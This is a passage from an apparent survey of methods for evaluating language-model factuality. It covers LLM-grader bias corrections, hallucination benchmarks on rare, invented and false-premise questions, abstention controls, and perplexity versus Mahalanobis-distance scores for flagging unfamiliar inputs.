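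| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −3.8 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, same $t$ and $f$ for both models | −5.7 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, the raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction nearly doubles the error, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. A second grader, Mistral Large, produced the same reversal. A grader's preference for its own model family can't explain the reversal, because the Gemma grader underrated the Gemma model. PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader's marks only to refine them, picks the right model but overstates its lead almost threefold. Even in maths, where the grader was about equally reliable for both models, the shared correction showed a clear difference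 between two models that were practically tied.

### Reducing these errors

When few answers are wrong, the most direct way to correct the grader's estimate is for a person to check every answer it flags. In the example of 1,000 answers, that person would read about 93 and find about 45 real errors. The resulting error rate of 4.5% is much closer to the truth than the grader's 9.25%. Checking a random sample of the answers that passed then helps estimate how many errors the grader missed. This method requires no assumption about how the grader performed on another subject.

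When there are too many flagged answers to read, the human audit should cover each subject and each model separately. A pooled audit of the two models in Fiedler's biology test would have hidden the difference between a J of 0.18 and one of 0.53. Fiedler recommends publishing J and both of the grader's rates, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. Models can share one correction only if the difference in J is close to zero, but the maths result shows that this isn't sufficient.

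Using several graders can help if they make different mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models from different developers tracked human ratings better than one large model did. However, agreement within a panel does not prove that a grade is correct. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. For ratings of answer quality, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people, but it was only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. A panel is therefore most useful for finding disputed answers to send to a person.

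A published score should come with the full grading prompt and the grader's version, since changing either can move results by more than the gap between two models. It should also include a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test questions and the human-labelled sample. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary 95% intervals, which treat the grader as perfect, almost never contained the true accuracy except at a few particular values. Intervals that allowed for grader error contained it about 95% of the time.

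## Test questions outside what the model has learned

Even a test with perfect grading measures performance only on the questions it contains. Testing how a model handles unfamiliar material requires questions whose answers the model has not learned. Outside evaluators can't look up what a commercial chatbot's training data contain, so they have to make an educated guess. Some ask about things that are probably missing from the data because they are too recent, too obscure or invented. Others ask about familiar subjects but reword the question or build in a false assumption.

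### Events after the training cutoff

A model can't have learned about an event that happened after its developer stopped collecting training data. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, relied on this in a 2026 trial, asking chatbots about false claims circulating online both before and after publishing its own articles on them. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the chatbots made dozens of major errors. The charity had earlier found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

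A model may know about some events after its official cutoff because later stages of training can include newer text. Other events are easy to predict. A model that names last year's prime minister as this year's will often be right without having learned anything new.

A date in the question can also be a cue, because a model can decline any question that mentions a recent enough year. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with an undated question, such as who holds the marathon record, where nothing in the wording indicates that the answer may have changed.

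### Rare facts and entities

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *KGHaluBench* that tests based on current events need constant updating. For their own test, they look for unfamiliar material among obscure people, places and works. The theory of the singleton rate also predicts errors on such facts.

KGHaluBench builds its questions from Wikidata, a database of about 118 million entities. The software picks an entity at random, favouring less common types such as paintings, and then picks three facts about it. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The software then prompts the model to write an overview of the entity in about 200 words that includes those facts.

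The grading software first sets aside abstentions, which earn one point out of three. It compares every other response with the entity's Wikipedia description, weighting similarity of meaning at 70% and shared words at 30%. A response that scores below a threshold counts as a hallucination. A response that passes counts as "aligned", and the software then checks the three facts and awards a point for each correct one.

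Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models, each on ten sets of 150 questions. Two small open models had exactly the same alignment rate but behaved very differently on the remaining questions:

| Model | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% |

Llama may know more than Gemma despite their equal alignment, because it declined nearly a third of the questions and might have given aligned answers to some of them. Robertson and colleagues instead take the equal alignment to mean that the models have an equal breadth of knowledge. Alignment also only means that a response resembles the Wikipedia description, not that it is correct. In both models' aligned responses, about half of the requested facts were wrong or missing.

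The percentages above are shares of all responses, including abstentions. Robertson and colleagues exclude abstentions in their main results, which gives hallucination rates of 43.6% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma and narrows the gap from 29 points to 17.

Bigger models were much better at recognising the entity. The average hallucination rate on this measure was 54.75% for the five smallest models and 11.91% for the larger proprietary ones. The gain on details was smaller, and about 40% of the stronger models' responses still contained exactly one wrong fact.

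These figures partly reflect factors other than obscurity. A response loses the same point for omitting a requested fact as for getting it wrong, so the test also measures how completely a model follows instructions. Wikidata covers some cultures and languages thinly. The first grading stage, which produced the figures of 30.0% and 58.7%, matched human judgement only 79% of the time.

### Things that do not exist

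Unlike questions about rare entities, questions about invented ones don't need a reference answer, because any confident description of something that doesn't exist is made up. HalluLens relies on this. Jung and Gonen (2026) object in *PHANTOMBENCH* that most earlier tests of this kind cover few subjects or use a language model to invent the names. They instead built more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones.

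The software invents terms by blending words and substituting the result into an existing phrase. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It invents names by attaching a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, as in "Methods in Intelligent Human", a conference that never took place. It then searches Dolma, an open collection of training text, and discards anything with an exact match. One of the models, OLMo-7B, was trained on the same version of Dolma, so the search checks its pretraining data directly. For the other models, the search is a good approximation.

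A language model judges whether each response abstains, and any that doesn't counts as a hallucination. Among six widely used small models, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3 70B hallucinated 50.9% of the time when asked what invented terms meant, compared with 26.4% for the 8B version. Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated about invented medical terms less often than its general counterpart (47.2% against 90.1%), but SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated about invented legal terms more often than the model it came from (89.7% against 63.8%).

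#### Invented, rare and common concepts

Testing models on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, is useful mainly if it predicts their behaviour on real but unfamiliar ones. To check this, Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts and 0.322 with those for common ones.

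Invented concepts are therefore a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when comparing models, though a correlation of 0.755 accounts for only 57% of the variation. The abstention rates themselves may also differ. A model could abstain on 80% of invented concepts and 50% of rare ones, and the correlation would still be high if other models showed a similar gap.

The correlation is also a problem because rare concepts are real, and questions about them often have answers. A model that treats them just like invented ones will sometimes deny that they exist or decline to discuss them.

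#### Abstentions that contain false statements

An abstention can contain made-up facts. A model might say that it doesn't recognise a festival and then describe a "similar" one that doesn't exist either. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 of them made specific factual claims about related concepts. Eleven of those, or 17.2% of all 64, contained false or invented content.

The sample is small, and sampling error alone would allow a figure from about 10% to 28%. But false content in abstentions could greatly raise a low hallucination rate. If 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions contained false content, the share of its responses with a fabrication would be about 23% rather than 7.3%.

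#### Names that sound wrong

A model may also pass because an invented name looks odd. For example, "Hama Battle of Fort" would make many readers suspicious even if they knew nothing about battles. Two people rated a sample of the invented concepts about as plausible as rare real ones, but they found the invented names of events and works less specific.

Other supposedly nonexistent terms make too much sense, such as "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explained the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would be making a fair inference. The test would count this as a hallucination unless the model added a caveat.

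### False premises and missing information

Some questions can't be answered even when the model knows the subject well. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" assumes a prize she never won. "Apples cost 40 pence each. How much did Tom pay?" leaves out how many he bought. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, collects many kinds of unanswerable question and tests whether models decline to answer them. According to Jung and Gonen, its main finding about reasoning models is that training a model to reason makes it worse at abstaining.

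PhantomBench examines false premises more closely by including several kinds of question about the same invented concept. "Where was X discovered?" assumes that X exists, while "Does X exist?" does not. The table gives hallucination rates on about a thousand invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where is it from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
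| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |

When asked whether invented terms exist, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never said yes, but it explained more than a third of them when asked what they mean. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so the failure comes largely from accepting the question's assumption that the term is real.

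The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did badly on the questions with a false premise, which fits the result from AbstentionBench. But GPT-OSS did better with more reasoning. Developers also train reasoning models differently from other models, and that training seems a likelier cause of the poor results than the length of the reasoning. Jung and Gonen left out responses in which these models ran out of space before giving a final answer, which may have affected the comparison.

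Questions like these measure how closely a model attends to the wording and how readily it contradicts the user, more than the limits of its knowledge. The question about Tom's apples involves only familiar facts, but it is an unfamiliar kind of problem because it has no solution, while most exercises in textbooks and tests have one.

### Familiar questions, altered or repeated

A model that answers a question correctly once may fail when someone rewords or repeats it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

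The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Given four tries within a family, they always got at least one right, and they got all four right 85.8% of the time on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Random slips could produce most of the drop. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row would all be right 88.5% of the time. This makes the result weaker evidence that small changes of wording confuse the models. It still matters to anyone who wants to automate a task, because a system that repeats a step thousands of times will run into those slips.

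The exam is also a weak test of factuality, since 73% of the wrong answers come from errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions aren't a fair sample of easy ones. This selection lowers scores for those five models and probably for closely related ones.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies a similar design to factual questions, giving about twenty models several wordings of each question from SimpleQA and from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This can reveal differences between models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models both score 50%. One might answer half of the questions correctly in every wording, while the other answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Rephrasing a question could fix many of the second model's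 errors but none of the first's.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of those questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent from one day to the next.

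So few questions give better evidence about the kinds of error than about how common they are. Consistency is also not always good. A chatbot that gives the same outdated answer every day is consistent, but it should have changed its answer when the policy changed.

### Difficulty is not unfamiliarity

A question can be hard even when its subject is familiar. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", a word that must have appeared many times in its training data. A question about an obscure subject can also be easy, because a model that has learned nothing about an Icelandic poet can guess that she was born in Reykjavík and often be right.

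If a model does well on the occupations of film stars and badly on the owners of minor paintings, the gap might come from the obscurity of the paintings or from the kind of fact. To isolate the effect of familiarity, an evaluator should ask for the same kind of fact about the same kind of entity and vary only how well known the entity is. KGHaluBench instead adjusts its scores for difficulty, using page views and similar signs of popularity. But the adjustment also uses the scores that models achieved on each type of entity, so it combines the effects of familiarity and entity type.

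An evaluator who uses a single run to pick equally hard familiar and unfamiliar questions may be matching them largely on noise. *Measured or Real?* (2026) examined 2,365 school science questions under 32 prompt configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. With a single configuration, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty was between 0.04 and 0.65, depending on the model. A reliability of 1 would mean that the differences between questions were the same under every configuration.

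### Leaks and web search

Published tests can end up in the training data of later models, including tests that ask about invented terms. Once a web page lists "entermolecule chemistry" as a nonexistent term, a model can learn that fact and pass the question without getting any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

The designers of these tests protect them in different ways. Jung and Gonen's software can generate new terms, and KGHaluBench draws new entities for every run. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of their prompts. Full Fact publishes its questions and benchmark answers, which lets readers check the work but makes the questions less useful for testing future models. Even when KGHaluBench asks a question that nobody has asked before, the answer is in a public database that developers could well have used for training.

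Web search changes what counts as unfamiliar. A model with search can easily find yesterday's election result, but not a fact recorded only in an unscanned newspaper. Jung and Gonen found that chatbots with search often decline to describe invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. They don't consider the problem solved. A search for a rare term may return a few pages that the model misreads, a search in a language other than English may miss things that exist, and some hospitals and security agencies can't allow searches.

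Models with web search may also fail to find evidence that exists online. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that web search was not enough to make models good fact-checkers. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, the best set-up reached a macro F1 of 0.90, up from 0.27. (Macro F1 averages the F-score over the possible verdicts, so that common verdicts don't dominate.) Fact-checking articles state a verdict, so the models mostly had to read it. A test with search switched on measures the search at least as much as the model, so evaluators should report results with and without it.

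### Why unanswerable questions need answerable controls

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any test made only of unanswerable questions. Partial credit for abstaining can also raise its score on other tests. On KGHaluBench, such a model would earn one point out of three on every question, or 33% before the adjustment for difficulty. Six of the 25 models scored less than that.

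The remedy is to include questions that the model should answer and compare the two abstention rates. If $a_u$ is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and $a_c$ the rate on answerable controls, a simple measure of selectivity is

$$J = a_u - a_c$$

This is Youden's J again, applied to refusals instead of grades. Three invented models show the difference it makes:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on controls | J |
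|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Cautious | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Selective | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

Without the controls, the most useful model ranks last. Jung and Gonen found some of this in practice. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B scored best on invented concepts but also tended to abstain more on common ones. Some of those abstentions may have been correct, since models often replied that a common concept has no particular date or place of origin.

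The controls also have to resemble the test questions. If every invented name is a strange string of words and every control is as famous as the Olympics, a model can get a high J by declining anything that looks strange, and it will then fail on real things with unusual names. A suitable control differs from the test question only in having an answer that the model could have learned:

| Design | Test question | Matched control |
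|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Who won the most recent World Cup? (held after the cutoff) | Who won the 2018 World Cup? |
| Rare entity | Where was a little-known botanist born? | Where was Charles Darwin born? |
| Invented term | What is entermolecule chemistry? | What is supramolecular chemistry? |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize? |
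| Missing information | Apples cost 40 pence each. How much did Tom pay? | Apples cost 40 pence each and Tom bought three. How much did he pay? |
| Altered question | A reworded version | The original wording |

A model may never have learned the answer to even a well-matched control question, and it should then decline. An evaluator can check by asking again with an open rubric that gives credit only for correct answers, so that declining has no advantage over guessing. If the model then answers correctly across several wordings of the question, its original refusal was probably unnecessary.

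## Why perplexity is a poor warning on unfamiliar inputs

Unlike test questions, users' questions come without reference answers, so a system that should hold back bad answers needs a warning sign it can compute without knowing the right answer. The perplexity of the model's own output is the candidate that takes the least computation, but it has weaknesses even on familiar inputs.

Suppose a model writes a biography of 100 tokens. It gives the birth year a probability of 0.9 and each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.95, so the perplexity is about 1.05. If the probability of the birth year drops to 0.1, the perplexity rises only to about 1.08. Lowering the probability of each of the other 99 tokens from 0.95 to 0.93 instead would have almost the same effect, so a reader can't tell from the score whether the date is doubtful or the prose is slightly unusual. The copying theorem described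 earlier covers the limit of this dilution, where the wrong token has almost no effect on the average.

One remedy is to compute perplexity over a single claim. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes matching each atomic claim to the tokens that express it. If the claim about the birth year is five tokens long, the same drop from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its perplexity from 1.06 to 1.65. This deals with the dilution, but token probabilities also reflect choices unrelated to truth. After a botanist's name, a biography could give her birthplace, her university or her best-known discovery. Each gets a low probability because the others were also possible, even if all three are correct.

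### Length and wording

The length of an answer also changes its perplexity. If a model answers "1871" as a single token with a probability of 0.4, the perplexity is 2.5. If the year has the same probability in a sentence with seven other tokens at 0.95 each, the perplexity is 1.17. A system that rejects everything above 1.5 would reject the short answer and accept the long one, though the year is equally uncertain in both.

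Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran GPT-2 Large on 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower perplexities. For example, a sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and the next sentence, about his popularity, had 187.9. Together they had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone, because the second sentence is much easier to predict with the first as context.

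Repetition lowers perplexity even more. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage three times reduced the average from 412 to 14. This makes perplexity a poor warning sign, because models sometimes get stuck in loops on material they handle badly. In a separate comparison, deleting only the final punctuation mark, which hardly affects a reader, raised the average from 169 to 280. A few very high values dominate these averages, but repeating ten tokens three times did not raise the perplexity of any passage.

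A correct answer can also get a low probability because the probability is split among several ways of writing it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada" because that wording is so rare.

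The same competition between wordings also distorts perplexity as a measure of confidence. Suppose a model is 95% sure that the answer is the United States, but splits that probability into 0.50 for "United States", 0.30 for "USA" and 0.15 for "United States of America". On another question, it gives "Canada" 0.60 and spreads the rest over other countries. If each answer is treated as one token, the perplexity is 2.0 for "United States" and 1.67 for "Canada", so the answer the model is more sure of looks less reliable.

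Holtzman and colleagues correct for this in multiple-choice tests by dividing the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:":

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

A rare wording has a low probability in both places, which cancels much of the penalty. With the largest GPT-3 model, this remedy raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science test OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions in ARC, another science test. A simpler remedy is to list the options in the prompt. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports that this can bring the total probability of the listed options close to 100%, but doesn't always improve accuracy. Neither remedy suits open questions, which have no list of possible answers. Scores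 based on meaning instead add up the probabilities of different wordings that mean the same thing.

### The summarization and translation tests

These problems can all occur on familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues showed what happens on unfamiliar ones, using a summarizer and a translator. The summarizer is PEGASUS-Large, tuned on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. The translator is a Transformer trained on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. Both have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output.

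For the summarizer, the near OOD inputs were articles from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and Newsroom, a set drawn from 38 publishers. The far OOD inputs were Reddit stories, forum threads and SAMSum, a set of casual dialogues. The translator received other news text, legal, medical and software texts, film subtitles, the Koran and Reddit comments.

The first test checked whether perplexity could separate these inputs from BBC articles. The OOD inputs are the positive cases, and MD and RMD are two distance scores explained below.

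| Input | Shift | Perplexity | Output MD | Output RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | near | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom | near | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | far | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum threads | far | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| SAMSum dialogues | far | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity does detect chat transcripts as unfamiliar. But its AUROC on CNN/DailyMail is 0.424, which is below chance, so the summarizer tends to be more confident about those articles than about the BBC articles it was tuned on. The summaries don't justify this confidence. For example, the model summarized an article about a man who fled from the police into a creek as "All images are copyrighted."

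In translation, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.343 for software texts, 0.359 for subtitles and 0.363 for medical texts. A user who treated high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar material would usually have trusted these texts more than ordinary news.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren and colleagues replaced perplexity with a distance between the new text and the training texts. As a Transformer processes a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. They averaged the encoder's final-layer hidden states over the input to get one vector $z$, the input embedding, and did the same with the decoder's over the output to get the output embedding. Similar texts tend to have nearby embeddings.

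The researchers then describe the cloud of training embeddings with a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. With $d$ dimensions, the negative log-probability density of a new embedding is

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

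Only the first term depends on $z$. Without the factor of one half, it is the Mahalanobis distance (MD):

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a deviation of two units from the mean contributes 1 to the score in the first direction and 16 in the second.

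A text can be far from the BBC average simply because it is odd by any standard. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) corrects for this with a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background collection. For summarization this was C4, the large web collection mentioned earlier. Comparing the two densities gives

$$-2\log\frac{p_{\text{train}}(z)}{p_{\text{background}}(z)} = \underbrace{\mathrm{MD}_{\text{train}}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_{\text{background}}(z)}_{\mathrm{RMD}(z)} + \text{constant}$$

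Suppose an eccentric BBC article has an MD of 50 from the BBC texts and 60 from the background, while a plain CNN article has MDs of 45 and 30. MD from the BBC texts alone ranks the BBC article as more unfamiliar. RMD subtracts the background distance, giving −10 for the BBC article and 15 for the CNN article, so it correctly ranks the CNN article as more unfamiliar.

For output embeddings, Ren and colleagues fit the training Gaussian to the reference summaries and the background Gaussian to summaries the model writes for C4 pages. The background needs no human summaries, and it includes the flaws that appear when the model works on unfamiliar text. All these scores reuse numbers the model already computes, so they add very little computation.

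### From unfamiliar inputs to bad outputs

Detecting a CNN article is useful only if the model summarizes it badly. To test whether the scores predict summary quality, Ren and colleagues collected 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between each score and these median ratings, with signs reversed where necessary so that a higher value means a better predictor.

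| Score | BBC | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output RMD, by rank | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity and both RMDs, by regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

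Perplexity's correlation with quality falls from 0.256 on BBC articles to 0.068 on SAMSum dialogues. With 100 summaries per source, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation as large as 0.13 in either direction, so 0.068 is no evidence of a relationship. The small samples also make the size of the fall uncertain, but the fall is more convincing because the correlation declines steadily across the four sources.

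The distance scores have almost no correlation with quality on BBC articles (0.015 and 0.053). Every BBC article is close to the training data, so the remaining differences in distance probably reflect things like subject matter rather than quality.

The same scores do better than perplexity on the four sources combined. The average rating was about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for SAMSum. A score that only identified the source would therefore correlate with quality in the mixed set, even if it could not tell which of two summaries from the same source was better. Input RMD is close to such a score, with a correlation of 0.336 overall but at most 0.133 within any source.

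Ren and colleagues describe perplexity as an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the data, and distance as an estimate of the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data. They combine the two measures in two ways. The first method fits a linear regression to a random tenth of the data, using word overlap with the reference summary to measure quality. The second adds each summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance, which requires no quality labels. Regression raises the overall correlation from 0.300 to 0.422, and adding ranks raises it to 0.415, so most of the improvement comes from having both kinds of information.

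The best detector of unfamiliar text was worse than RMD at predicting quality. A simple classifier trained to separate output embeddings of BBC text from those of background text had an AUROC of 0.989 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.958 for RMD. But its overall correlation with quality was 0.213, compared with 0.385 for RMD. The classifier gives near and far OOD texts similar scores, whereas RMD scores for news from other publishers fall between those for BBC articles and dialogues, as does output quality.

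Even on familiar articles, a separate model that checks whether the article implies the summary does better than perplexity, with a correlation of 0.337 on BBC text. That model takes much more compute to run, and the regression still scored higher across the four sources (0.422 versus 0.381).

### Quality-against-abstention curves

A correlation doesn't tell a developer how much better the summaries get if the system withholds the doubtful ones. For this, Ren and colleagues plot quality against abstention. They sort the $N$ outputs from most to least trusted, withhold the least trusted share $\alpha$, and average the quality $q$ of the rest:

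$$Q(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^{(1-\alpha)N} q_{(i)}$$

If five summaries have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, withholding the two that the score ranks worst leaves an average rating of 4 if the ranking is perfect, 3 on average if it is random, and 2 if it is backwards. With a good score, the curve of average rating against the number of summaries withheld therefore rises early.

For summarization, the summaries kept by the combined scores had the highest average rating at almost every abstention rate, and output RMD alone beat perplexity at almost every rate. The differences were modest, with an area under the curve of 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD and 0.481 for the regression. The rank-based score withheld summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all of the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of the total.

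Perplexity held up better in translation. Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT, a model that scores a translation against a reference. Perplexity's correlation with BLEURT fell from 0.309 on held-out training material to between 0.22 and 0.23 on the Koran, medical texts, software texts and subtitles. Perplexity was better than the distance score at choosing which translations to withhold, until the system was withholding about 65% of them. Combining the two scores still raised the overall correlation with quality, from 0.286 for perplexity alone to as much as 0.361.

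### The legal texts

Every method in the translation test failed to detect legal text as OOD. The AUROC was 0.392 for perplexity, 0.389 for input RMD and 0.355 for output RMD, and no method exceeded 0.511. Ren and colleagues looked for an explanation in the vocabulary and found that 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal texts also occurred in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other test set, including held-out text from the training source (45.4%).

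Not flagging the legal texts was correct as a judgment of quality, because their translations were the best of all, with a BLEURT score of 0.781 compared with 0.674 for the held-out text. The Koran, which input RMD detected with an AUROC of 0.957, had the worst translations, with a score of 0.491. A detector that flagged the legal texts would have led the system to withhold its best translations. The label "OOD" means only that a text came from a different source, so it is a poor substitute for measuring whether the model can handle the text.

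### Repeating the tests

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues repeated much of this work with the same summarizer in *AP-OOD* (2026). Perplexity again fell below chance on CNN/DailyMail, with an AUROC of 0.417. Output RMD again performed well, at 0.934, but plain output MD reached only 0.627, far below the 0.944 that Ren and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human summaries, while Hofmann and colleagues describe using embeddings that the decoder generates. Whatever the reason, plain MD looks much less dependable than RMD.

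The translation results changed more. Perplexity detected both software texts and subtitles with an AUROC of 0.913, up from 0.343 and 0.359 respectively in the original study. On average it slightly outperformed plain output MD. Hofmann and colleagues argue that perplexity suits translation because the source sentence allows few correct outputs, whereas an article has many good summaries that share the probability. This is plausible, but it can't explain why perplexity did so badly on the same task in 2022. The new study's translator was trained for 100,000 steps and the old one for two million, so perplexity's value as a warning may depend on the particular model. If so, a good result with one translator would be weak evidence about another.

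Hofmann and colleagues also show that distance scores have their own dilution problem, because averaging token embeddings can hide what makes a text abnormal. In their toy example, every normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every abnormal text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so the distance between them can't separate the two groups. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight more heavily when averaging. It raised the AUROC on CNN/DailyMail input embeddings from 0.690 for plain Mahalanobis distance to 0.975.

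### Decoder-only models

Chatbots generally use decoder-only models, and Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on these too, but later results are less encouraging. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on the public Pile dataset, with text from 4chan and Twitter, company reports, clinical notes and articles about long COVID. The average AUROC was 0.776 for perplexity, 0.678 for MD and 0.867 for AP-OOD.

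Perplexity beat MD here, but it was measured on the input text, since the model wrote nothing. Input perplexity is a more reasonable sign of unfamiliarity than output perplexity because the model's own word probabilities have not shaped the text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a proxy for how far a statement lies from the training data. For the open model OLMo, a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in the training data. A system could therefore use input perplexity to detect unfamiliar wording without relying on output perplexity to judge whether the answer is right.

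Distance scores have also done badly at predicting which answers are wrong. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) report in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* that distances based on whole-text averages had done substantially worse than trivial baselines in selective generation with large models. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) argues that such distances don't work for mathematical reasoning either.

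Choosing the reference is part of the difficulty, because a chatbot, unlike the BBC summarizer, has no single tuning set to compare with. Even with full access to the training data, RMD would reveal little about a model pretrained on general web text. RMD subtracts the distance to general web text from the distance to the training data. The Gaussians for the two would be nearly the same, so the difference would be close to zero for every input. An input close to the training data might still get a bad answer, since, as Vazhentsev and colleagues point out, a model may perform badly on some of the material it was trained on.

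One method measures distance from the model's own good answers instead of from its training data. It collects responses that meet a quality threshold, fits a Gaussian to their tokens' hidden states at each layer, and averages the distances of a new response's tokens from that Gaussian. A regression then combines the results across layers, optionally with the probability of the whole response. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, this substantially improved on existing scores. But the method needs graded answers, so it loses perplexity's main advantage, which is that it needs no labels.

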